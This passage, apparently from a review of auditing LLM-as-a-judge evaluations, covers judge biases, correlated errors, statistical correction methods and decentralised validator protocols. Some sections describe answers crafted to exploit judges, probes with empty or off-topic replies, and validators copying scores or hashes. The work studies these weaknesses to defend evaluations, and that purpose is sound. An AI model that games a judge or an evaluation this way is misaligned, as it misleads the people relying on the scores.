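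Pardasani and Singh's two main tables contain 36 comparisons between a judge and an author. Three have p-values below 0.05, and about two would be expected by chance alone. Pardasani and Singh do not appear to have corrected for the number of comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, a standard method, would require a p-value below 0.0014 (0.05 divided by 36), and none of the 36 meets that threshold. They also tested smaller groups of questions separately, which made it more likely that a striking result would appear by chance.

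The samples were small and uneven. Some comparisons used all 29 questions in a category and others as few as six. The text also conflicts with the formula, which subtracts the score with the name shown from the anonymous score. A positive gap should therefore mean that the score fell when the name was shown, but the text describes it as a rise. Pardasani and Singh describe the study as a pilot, and it is best read as a reason to run a larger test.

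Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, more tightly controlled test in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. To avoid any writing style that a judge might recognise, they had ten LLMs each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and repeat this 30 times. The same LLMs then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. For each judge, the team matched 40 of its own selections with 40 from other models that it had scored nearly the same. The judge then scored all 80 again, sometimes with the label "your own selection" and sometimes with a label attributing them to another language model.

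The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label. Most judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

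### Self-preference

A judge could favour its own answers even when the author's name is hidden. This bias is difficult to measure, because a strong model that prefers its own answer to a weak model's may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for not separating this bias from correct judgement. According to Chae and colleagues, it attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing hard questions.

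Ansari and colleagues tried to remove the effect of answer quality by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven judges rank that answer fourth on average, its self-preference is two places. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Self-preference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

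Counting wins would have given a different picture of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals, but the other judges also placed its answers about second on average. Its self-preference was 0.97 places, close to the maximum, because an answer in second place can rise by only one. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 18.8% of rivals, but this was still slightly higher than the other judges ranked it.

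Showing the models' names reduced self-preference by only 0.09 places. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of labels in Chae and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that their label directly identified the work as the judge's own, whereas a judge that sees "GPT-5.6 Sol" may not recognise the name as its own. Cai and colleagues found that models are often unsure of exactly which model they are.

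When the selections had no labels, Chae and colleagues found no general self-preference after adjusting for selection quality and judge strictness. This result excludes two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. The judges read selections of story elements, which lack the style, format and medical opinions of the full medical answers used in the other study.

Some of the effect in the medical study could come from medical assumptions that a model applies both when answering and when judging. If a model wrongly ranks a drug as the best treatment, it will recommend the drug in its answer and then approve of that recommendation as a judge. This inflates the model's score as favouritism would, but removing stylistic clues would not fix it. Ansari and colleagues have not finished collecting doctors' reviews, so the study shows that judges disagree with one another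 about their own answers but does not yet show which judges are right.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) avoided this problem by using requirements that a program can check, such as "no commas". The paper measured how often a judge passed requirements that an answer had actually failed. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other models' failures, the ratio of the two rates is 1.5. Any ratio above 1 indicates self-preference.

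On IFEval, a test of following instructions, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, where the judge has to say whether a program passes a given test, most ratios were significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but it compares two small error rates, since GPT-5 was right about 97% of the time. Some judges were harsher on themselves. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.71 on the medical benchmark HealthBench, although the reference there was a majority vote of LLMs, not a program.

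Clear requirements make judging less subjective but don't eliminate self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much weaker when judges checked requirements one by one than when they compared two answers directly, but it still shifted models' HealthBench scores by up to 10 points.

### Correlated errors between judges

Evaluators often use a panel of judges and accept the majority's verdict. This corrects errors only when the judges make different ones. On IFEval, a panel of five models from different families showed less self-preference than its members did individually.

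The correlation between two judges' errors is 0 if one judge's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always make mistakes on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the average correlation between pairs of judges is r, then k judges are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. Kohli tested nine LLMs from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes.

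The panel's majority verdict matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, while the best single judge matched it on 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and correct on 290 of them (90.9%), so an auditor who treated unanimous verdicts as certain would have been wrong on the other 29.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. On some of these, all nine judges may have chosen a reasonable reading that most people did not, which would count as a shared error. But shared errors are not limited to such items, since the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where its accuracy was much higher.

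Asking one model several times helps even less. Yang and colleagues sampled the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar and found error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five verdicts are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. Using five verdicts instead of one raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

Judges from different model families are a better choice, but their errors are still correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any single judge.

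Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds. When a weak judge debated a strong one, accuracy rose by as much as 31.7 points from its first-round level. But the evaluation software recorded any first-round reply it could not read as a vote for answer A, and it did not save the replies. Some of the improvement may have come from later replies being readable. An auditor who finds that a judge favours the first answer should therefore check how the evaluation software handles unreadable replies before attributing the preference to the model.

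### Answers written to win undeserved grades

If a judge rewards length or a confident tone, a model trained on its grades may learn to give longer and more confident answers that are no more accurate. Someone can also write an answer specifically to influence the judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies, several of which describe deliberate manipulation of judges. Usami and colleagues cite research in which systems that gave no useful answers achieved high win rates by exploiting regularities in how judges grade.

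An auditor can test whether a judge gives credit to answers that deserve none by having it grade empty replies, answers to a different question, and text that comments on the grading without attempting the task. If any of these pass, the judge has a weakness. The auditor should then search the saved outputs for similar passages, because the judge may still have graded the run correctly if no answer exploited that weakness.

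Ordinary bias tests do not cover this risk well. They measure how a judge reacts to typical variations in length or layout, but someone trying to fool the judge can test many unusual inputs and keep the one that works best.

### Matching the tests to the audited task

A judge's results on one set of material often don't predict its results on another. In Dev and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores varied most from test to test on the essays and least on HarmBench, while the opposite was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usami and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b never preferred one of two identical programs in 96 trials under a neutral prompt, but preferred one of two identical RewardBench 2 answers in 2 of 102 trials. The prompts also differed, so the cause is unclear, but passing the first test would not have guaranteed passing the second.

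The auditor of Model X should test the judge on Model X's own saved answers, with the original prompt, settings and software. Useful tests include resending the same answers, changing their layout, adding padding and replacing correct final answers with wrong ones. Swapping the order of two answers is irrelevant because the judge grades one answer at a time against a reference. If Model X and the judge come from the same family, the auditor should also have an unrelated judge grade the same answers.

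Suppose experts confirm that 50 of the answers are correct, and the auditor changes the final result in each. If the judge still passes five of them, it misses about 10% of these planted errors, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 22%. Its miss rate on Model X's real errors may be higher, because a model's real mistake usually comes with reasoning that supports it, while a changed result contradicts the working above it.

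A judge could pass all these tests and still misgrade Model X. It might not know enough chemistry to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar form, and would then reject that answer whatever its layout or length. Only comparing the judge's grades with labels from people who know the subject would reveal the mistake.

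## How judge errors change scores and rankings

An auditor can also use expert labels to estimate what a model would have scored without the judge's mistakes. The estimate can be several points above or below the published score, and correcting the scores of two models can reverse their ranking.

### From true accuracy to judged score

Let p be the share of a model's answers that are really correct, s the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and c the share of wrong answers that it fails. The judge also passes a share 1 − c of the wrong answers, so its overall pass rate q is

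q = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Solving for p gives the error-correction formula:

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers, with s = 0.90 and c = 0.80. The true accuracy is then 0.50/0.70, or 71.4%. As a check, the judge passes 6,429 of the 7,143 correct answers and 571 of the 2,857 wrong ones, which makes 7,000 in all.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this formula from medical statistics. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

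If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, its mistakes cancel only when a model's true accuracy is two-thirds. Weaker models score too high and stronger ones too low. A model that is right 30% of the time scores 41%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 83%. The judge shrinks the gap from 60 points to 42 but keeps the order, as long as its error rates are the same for both models.

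The denominator, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers at the same rate. Unlike kappa, it doesn't depend on the share of answers that are correct.

### Uncertainty in the error rates

An auditor has to estimate s and c from labelled answers. Suppose experts label a further 210 answers, drawn at random, and find 150 correct and 60 wrong. The judge passes 135 of the 150 and fails 48 of the 60, which gives the same s and c as before. The standard error of the corrected score is approximately

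√[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)²·c(1 − c)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)

Here n is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled wrong and correct answers. If the auditor knew s and c exactly, the 95% margin would be ±1.3 points. Because they are estimated from only 60 and 150 labelled answers, the margin is ±6.5 points. Having the judge grade a million more answers would reduce it only to ±6.4, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of labels.

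Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than ten points wide. The judge in that example passes 30% of all answers and 30% of wrong ones, so the corrected accuracy is zero. The interval is narrow partly because accuracy can't go below zero. If the same judge passed 70% of all answers, the formula would require about 540 labels.

They also tested the method on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using a tenth of the votes as labels and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in at least 95% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average.

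### Ranking reversals

Suppose model A answers 60% of items correctly and model B answers 64% correctly. The judge accepts 95% of correct answers from both. It rejects 85% of B's wrong answers but only 70% of A's, perhaps because A's wrong answers come with more convincing explanations.

A: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 69.0%

B: 0.64 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.15 = 66.2%

B is four points better than A but scores 2.8 points lower. A larger test would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Raw agreement would not reveal the problem either, since the judge correctly grades 85% of A's answers and 91% of B's.

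Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with the true labels on a share r of every model's answers, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only when their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). Even with 99% agreement, the true scores must differ by more than two percentage points.

They also describe a case in which the ranking reverses. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and grades two models against its own answers. Model C gets the same 80 right plus five more, and model D gets the same 80 plus 15 more. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, C gives the same answer as the judge 15 times and D does so five times. C therefore scores 95 and D scores 85, although their true scores are 85 and 95.

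In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) reports a case in real data where an LLM judge reversed the ranking of two models. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 2.5 7B 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, scored them at 69.9% and 82.6%. It marked about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers as wrong, but only 1% of Qwen's. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also ranked Qwen above the model from its own family, so favouritism towards that family can't explain the reversal.

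Some of these "errors" may have been reasonable verdicts. Fiedler removed the final answer letter and asked the judge whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer, but the reference label recorded only whether the letter was right. If Gemma often chose the right letter with little reasoning, the judge could reasonably have failed those answers. The reversal would then come partly from a mismatch between the judge's instructions and the label.

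### Prediction-powered inference

In the example with 210 labels, the auditor could have ignored the judge. Experts found 150 of the 210 answers correct, which is 71.4% with a margin of ±6.1 points. That is slightly more precise than the corrected judge score, even though the corrected score also uses 10,000 extra verdicts from the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula does better than human labels alone. If s and c are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, and even then the formula does better only for some true accuracies. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

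Prediction-powered inference combines both kinds of evidence. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to work by Angelopoulos and colleagues in 2023. The auditor starts with the judge's pass rate on the large set and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the small set:

estimate = judge's pass rate (large set) + [human pass rate − judge's pass rate] (small set)

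In the example, the judge passed 147 of the 210 labelled answers (70.0%) and the experts passed 150 (71.4%). The estimate is therefore 70.0% + 1.4% = 71.4%. It is more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone because the judge and the experts disagreed on only 27 answers, so the average difference between them varies little from sample to sample.

A tuned version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the estimate's variance. The weight here is about two-thirds. If the judge is useless, the weight falls to zero and the estimate is just the human average.

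| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 70.0% | ±0.9 |
| Error-correction formula | 71.4% | ±6.5 |
| Human labels only | 71.4% | ±6.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 71.4% | ±4.9 |
| PPI++ | 71.4% | ±4.5 |

The uncorrected score has by far the smallest margin, but the margin leaves out the judge's errors.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the formula in large samples if the labelled answers are a random sample of the same material. The formula uses the labels only to estimate error rates. It does not use the share of answers that were correct (150 of 210), which is direct evidence about p.

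The formula has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labelled answers come from a harder or easier test. If only half the labelled answers were correct and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would pass 55% of them, five points too many. Prediction-powered inference would subtract those five points from 70% and report 65%. The formula would still give 71.4%, because it only requires s and c to be the same on both tests.

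### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues showed that the number of human labels a judge can save depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, each human label can be worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. They also proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half, so no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

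Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge's verdict is correct for 90 of the 100. In the best case, the judge fails all ten wrong answers and its ten errors are correct answers that it also fails, so only half of the answers it fails are wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 100 labels with the judge's help are worth at most 180 without it. That figure approaches 200 as the accuracy of the model and the judge rises together. A judge that passes everything would also be correct for 90 answers, but it would save no labels.

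The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The true scores and the judge's verdicts are both pass or fail.
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The estimate is right on average and uses no information about which items are hard.
- The judge agrees with the true label on at least half of the model's answers, but on no larger a share than the model gets right.

The last assumption suits the newest models, which may be better than any available judge. It fails when judging is much easier than answering, for instance because the judge has a reference answer. In the 210-label example, the judge assessed 87% of the answers correctly, while the model answered only 71% correctly. Even so, each label was worth at most 1.9. If s and c had both been 0.95, each label would have been worth up to 4.5.

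Dorner and colleagues' experiments with models from 2024 and earlier gave similar results. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the factor stayed below two on MMLU and MT-Bench, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Letting the judge return a probability instead of pass or fail helps a little. Dorner and colleagues proved that the limit of two still applies to prediction-powered inference if the judge is no better than the model, and that it rises to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes. The proof doesn't cover every other correction method.

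Another option is to choose which answers people label. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives rules for deciding which items need an expensive rater when a cheap one is also available. The savings depend partly on how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread. For example, labelling more proofs helps if a judge is reliable on short answers but poor on long proofs. If errors are equally likely on every item, choosing items this way doesn't help. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends the method to rankings in which earlier votes determine which models people compare next.

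*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds limits on the judge's error rates to the calculation. For example, if an evaluator knows that a judge passes at most 20% of wrong answers, fewer labels may be enough. A wrong limit would bias the result.

Unell and colleagues' Metric Match method drops the requirement that its estimate be right on average, but it estimates a judge's reliability rather than a model's score.

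### Correction without human labels

Some evaluators try to correct for a judge's preference for long answers by using only its verdicts. They fit a statistical model in which each verdict depends on how much the two answers differ in quality and in length, then subtract the effect of length.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that pairwise verdicts can't separate a judge's bias toward length from a real difference in quality. Suppose long answers beat short ones as often as if they were one unit better. They may really be one unit better, or they may be equally good and the judge adds one unit for length. Both explanations predict the same result for every pair, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help. The correction for length works only by assuming that length and quality are unrelated.

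Xu and colleagues tested the method on answers they had built to satisfy that assumption. For five cheap but competent judges, the share of the five best answers that the ranking found rose by 20 to 32 percentage points. The method made no difference for the strongest judges. On two existing datasets, SummEval and Nectar, it made the results worse.

An evaluator can use a few trusted labels to check whether the correction helps. With at least ten labels, the team's check never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 decisions. To isolate the effect of length, an evaluator can also write a short and a long version of the same content and have the judge compare both with other answers, much as swapping the order of two answers isolates position bias.

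### Borrowed error rates

Measuring s and c once and reusing them for other models saves expensive expert time, but it can make a false lead larger. In the example of models A and B, applying B's error rates to both would put A at 67.5% and B at 64%, widening A's false lead from 2.8 points to 3.5.

Fiedler tested this on four MMLU-Pro subjects. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in points, with Mistral Large as the judge. A negative number means Qwen was ahead.

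| Subject | True lead | Uncorrected | Formula, Qwen's error rates for both | Formula, each model's own rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

Borrowing Qwen's error rates made the estimated lead less accurate in every subject. Using each model's own rates didn't solve the problem in biology, where the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The interval was so wide because the formula divides by Youden's J, which was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers. Of the three corrected estimates, PPI++ came closest in maths, law and engineering, but it overstated the biology lead by ten points. Fiedler used a single random split between labelled and unlabelled questions, so part of that error may be due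 to chance.

In law, the judge passed about 70% of both models' answers, while Gemma was right on 33% and Qwen on 31%. The uncorrected lead was almost exactly right, but only because the judge overstated both scores by nearly the same amount.

Fiedler recommends reporting s, c and J for each model, with intervals, and checking whether J differs between models. If J clearly differs, the models can't share error rates, but sharing them can still be unsafe when no clear difference is found. In maths, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet correcting with shared error rates gave Qwen a statistically significant lead that did not exist.

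A judge's error rates also change between tasks. Mistral Large marked 80% of Qwen's wrong answers as wrong in engineering, but only 34% in law. Correcting Qwen's law score with the engineering rates would give an impossible accuracy of 111%. Most such errors are harder to spot because the corrected score looks plausible.

Rates measured last month may be out of date too. Usami and colleagues treat any change to the judge's model version, prompt template, rubric, settings, answer-reading code or serving software as creating a new judge. Suppose an update lowers c from 0.80 to 0.70. The judged score of a model that is still right 71.4% of the time would rise from 70.0% to 72.9%, and correcting it with the old rates would give 75.5%. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses how to tell such a change in the judge from a change in the system it grades. An auditor who has kept a set of labelled answers can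 measure the new rates by running the updated judge on them, without paying for more labels.

### Unrepresentative or wrong labels

Evaluators often choose answers for labelling that cover every kind of verdict. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), experts checked 15 answers from each of nine models for each type of score, spread as evenly as possible over the judge's grades. This tests the judge on rare cases, but according to the paper, the results don't represent the judge's average agreement with the experts on the benchmark.

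Using such a sample in the error-correction formula can cause a large error. Suppose an auditor of the 10,000 answers labels 100 that the judge passed and 100 that it failed, and finds 92 and 24 correct. Calculating directly from these counts gives s = 92/116 and c = 76/84, and the formula returns 87% instead of 71%. The error arises because answers the judge failed make up half the sample but only 30% of the full set. Weighting the two groups by their real sizes corrects this, giving 0.70 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.24, or about 72%.

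No weighting can correct for wrong labels. If experts accept 10% of the model's wrong answers, prediction-powered inference will converge to 74.3% instead of 71.4%, however many labels they provide. The margin of error won't include this error, because the calculation assumes the labels are correct.

Labels from another model carry a similar risk. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with that model. If a labelling model and a judge make the same errors, the estimates of s and c will be too high, and the correction will leave those errors in the score. An auditor can check for shared errors by having experts relabel a random sample without seeing either model's verdicts.

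## Decentralised evaluation with many validators

When one auditor checks a score, readers have to trust that auditor. Several projects instead divide the work among many validators, independent participants who run, grade or check evaluations, so that no validator can decide the result alone. Some projects store their records on a blockchain, a shared ledger copied across many computers, which makes old entries very hard to change.

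The designers all call their systems decentralised, but the systems distribute different parts of the work. In DEP, each benchmark's author hosts and grades it on their own server. In InfiCoEvalChain, many computers run the same test on the same model. In PeerBench, many people write and review the questions. In TRUST and Proof of Quality, many graders judge the same output.

| System | Record kept | Who can check it | Evidence so far |
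|---|---|---|---|
| DEP | Answers and logs on the user's computer | Only the benchmark's author can regrade, unless the answer key is public | Working software, tried by its developers and eight paid participants |
| InfiCoEvalChain | Each validator's score, on a blockchain | Anyone can recompute the median, but checking a score takes a new run | Real model runs with simulated rewards |
| PeerBench | A hash of each test before use, and the full test afterwards | Anyone, once the test is public | A public prototype, with no measured results |
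| TRUST | Votes on a blockchain, with the encrypted reasoning stored elsewhere | Anyone can recount the votes, but only key holders can read what was graded | Headline results with no description of the experiments |
| Proof of Quality | Not specified | Not specified | Saved outputs and simulated attacks |

None of these projects has reported a case in which independent validators, with their own money at stake, caught a false score.

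### Tests hosted by their authors

*DEP* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep answer keys from leaking into training data. The user's software fetches the questions from the benchmark's server, gives them to the model and sends back its answers. The server grades the answers against a key that never leaves it, then returns the scores. Benchmark authors who don't mind publishing the key can release the whole server for people to run on their own computers. By February 2026 the team had adapted more than 60 benchmarks.

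To test usability, the team ran 12 models on ten benchmarks and had eight paid participants prepare benchmarks in several ways. Writing a script from scratch took them 45 minutes per benchmark on average, adapting the benchmark to DEP took 69, and adapting it to an existing central framework took 92. Once someone had adapted a benchmark to DEP, the next user needed three minutes and no new code. Adapting a benchmark to DEP thus takes 24 minutes longer than writing a script, but it saves time overall once a second person uses the benchmark.

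No experiment tested whether DEP detects false results, and DEP would probably miss many. The server can't verify which model wrote the answers, so a user could submit a stronger model's answers under a weaker model's name. The scores can also reveal the answer key. If the server returns a grade for every question, a user can work out the key to a four-option test by submitting all As, then all Bs, then all Cs. Authors could limit the number of submissions, or slow the leak by returning only the total score.

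Hiding the answer key also makes the grading harder to audit. A preview version of Gemini 3 Flash did relatively poorly when the team ran it on the maths benchmark GSM8K, which they took as a sign of weak mathematical reasoning. An outsider might suspect the settings or the grader instead, and could regrade the saved outputs because GSM8K's answers are public. If the key were private, only the benchmark's author could regrade them.

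### Many runs of the same test

Yang and colleagues designed InfiCoEvalChain to average out the run-to-run variation described earlier and to make a score hard for any one party to falsify. An evaluation has five stages:

1. Validators deposit tokens before they join, which makes it expensive for one person to pose as many.
2. The protocol selects validators with good reputations. It marks down those who have already done many tasks and avoids picking people with similar skills, employers and backgrounds.
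3. It divides the test into portions of similar difficulty and gives each question to several validators.
4. Each validator runs its portion and publishes a hash of its score, then reveals the score after a deadline.
5. The protocol finds the median score and shares 100 tokens among the validators, with more for those closest to the median.

A validator's share is proportional to

w = exp(−(s − M)² / 2σ²)

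Here s is the validator's score, M is the median score, and σ is 1 to 1.5 times the scores' median distance from M. Suppose five validators report 79.0, 83.5, 84.0, 84.2 and 84.6. Then M is 84.0 and the median distance from M is 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the validators receive about 0, 20, 33, 31 and 16 tokens.

This rule rewards validators for agreeing, which doesn't always reflect honest work. The validator who reported 84.6 may have run the test perfectly but is paid half as much as the one who reported 84.0. Yang and colleagues expect the truth to be a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

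When validators check a published score, however, that score is an even more obvious answer. If a developer has announced 84.0, a lazy validator can submit 84.0 without running the evaluation. Hiding the validators' scores from one another doesn't prevent this, because the developer's score is already public. If enough validators copy it, the median will match the announced score even if it is false, and a validator who honestly measured 79.0 will earn nothing.

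The team simulated the rewards and included no dishonest validators. About 70 simulated validators, or 3%, earned almost nothing, which the team presents as successful outlier detection. But these were presumably honest runs with unusual settings or bad luck.

The paper's main result is that the standard deviation of a model's score fell from 1.67 points to 0.28 under decentralised evaluation. But each decentralised score was an average of ten smaller runs. For the five models with detailed results on HumanEval, the standard deviation averaged 1.92 points for single runs and 0.51 for decentralised scores. Averaging ten independent runs would alone have reduced it to about 0.61. A single laboratory could therefore get nearly the same stability by running the test ten times and averaging the scores.

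The decentralised runs also used a range of settings, so they measured something different from a score at one fixed setting. Qwen3 14B averaged 54.7% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench in the centralised runs and 43.5% in the decentralised ones. The lower figure may fairly estimate the model's performance across many settings, but it would not show that a publisher who reported 54.7% was wrong.

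Yang and colleagues also underestimate how many validators their formula requires. For a margin of error of four points at 80% confidence, they calculate about 28, but ln(2/0.2) / (2 × 0.04²) is about 720. With 28 validators, the margin would be about 20 points. The formula is very conservative because it allows for scores anywhere between 0% and 100%. Scores from real runs of one model vary far less, so a few dozen validators may still be enough.

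The paper lists its individual runs, which lets readers catch mistakes. Its summary gives Qwen3 14B a centralised score of 96.1% on MMLU, the same as its score on GSM8K. The ten MMLU runs average 85.0%, so the summary probably repeats the GSM8K score by mistake.

Adding validators can't correct a fault that affects all of them. The team also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model that runs only on servers Google controls or authorises. If those servers supplied a different model, every validator would report the same misleading score.

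### Commit-reveal

Validators who can see each other's scores can copy them instead of doing the work. A commit-reveal protocol prevents this by making everyone fix their score before anyone shows it. Pardasani and Singh use one for a slightly different purpose, which is to stop an LLM judge from changing its score after learning who wrote an answer:

1. The judge grades an anonymous answer and gives it, say, 7 out of 10.
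2. The judge's software picks a long random number, called a salt, and computes a hash of the score and the salt together.
3. It publishes the hash on the ledger.
4. Once the ledger has recorded the hash, the software for the model that wrote the answer reveals the model's identity.
5. The judge's software publishes the score and the salt. A program on the ledger hashes them again and accepts the score only if the result matches the earlier hash.

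Without the salt, the hash would not hide the score, because anyone could hash the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and see which result matches. A pass-or-fail vote would have only two possibilities to try. With a 128-bit salt, each score has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible hashes, far too many to check.

Validators could still copy each other despite the salt, because the hash in the formulas for InfiCoEvalChain and TRUST covers only the salt and the score or vote. A validator could publish another validator's hash as its own, wait for the other validator to reveal its values, and then reveal the same ones. Adding each validator's ledger address to the hash input would prevent this, because a copied hash would not match when checked with the copier's address.

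The ledger proves that the score was fixed before the author's name appeared there, but not that the judging was blind. The operator might have put the name in the judge's prompt or, as Pardasani and Singh acknowledge, the judge might have recognised the author's writing style. The operator might also have run the judge several times and published the hash of the score they liked best.

Pardasani and Singh programmed the judge's software to withhold the name, but the ledger contains no evidence of which software ran. They suggest adding secure enclaves, which could provide that evidence. The hash should also cover the answer and the judge's prompt and model version. Otherwise, the operator could later attach the score to a different answer.

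The demonstration used Anvil, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain that can run on one computer. The demonstration shows that the steps work, but whoever controls that computer can restart the ledger and write a new history. A public blockchain would be much harder to rewrite.

### The arithmetic of majority votes

Suppose seven judges each grade an answer correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if at least four of them are. The chance that exactly four are right is 35 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2³, or 11.5%. Adding the chances for five (27.5%), six (36.7%) and seven (21.0%) gives a 96.7% chance that the majority is right.

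If seven judges are each right 80% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right only 80% of the time. Real judges fall between this case and full independence. Suppose that six judges copy the seventh on a random 39% of items, and that all seven vote independently on the rest. The correlation between their errors is then 0.39, about what Kohli measured for nine LLMs. The majority is right on 80% of the copied items and 96.7% of the rest, which is 90.2% overall.

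Dishonest judges do more damage. If two of the seven always vote for the wrong verdict, at least four of the five honest judges must be right for the majority to be right, which happens 73.7% of the time. The panel is then less reliable than one honest judge. A majority vote works only if most participants are both honest and right, whereas Verde, the refereed protocol described earlier, needs only one honest participant because it recomputes the disputed step.

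### TRUST's guarantee against dishonest auditors

In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) describe a voting system that they say guarantees correct results even if 30% of participants are adversarial. The system grades a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. In their example, two models each give a 58-year-old heart patient the correct stroke-risk score of 2. One model applies all eight scoring rules. The other confuses the patient's age with his weight and skips a rule, but by chance its mistakes don't change the total, so a check of the final answers alone would pass both models.

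TRUST splits the reasoning into steps and sends them to different auditors. Ordinary software checks calculations, LLMs check most of the reasoning, and human experts check the hardest steps. A step passes if about two-thirds of the votes, weighted by each auditor's deposit, support it. Each auditor sees only fragments, so none can copy the developer's full reasoning. Huang and colleagues concede that this can hide errors that span several fragments. A skipped rule might be one such error, since no auditor would receive the missing step.

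The guarantees in the mathematical analysis are weaker than those in the abstract. The analysis assumes that honest human experts are wrong 30% of the time and that at most 10% of experts are dishonest. It also assumes that no LLM auditor is dishonest, which is hard to justify in a network where anyone who puts down a deposit can run one.

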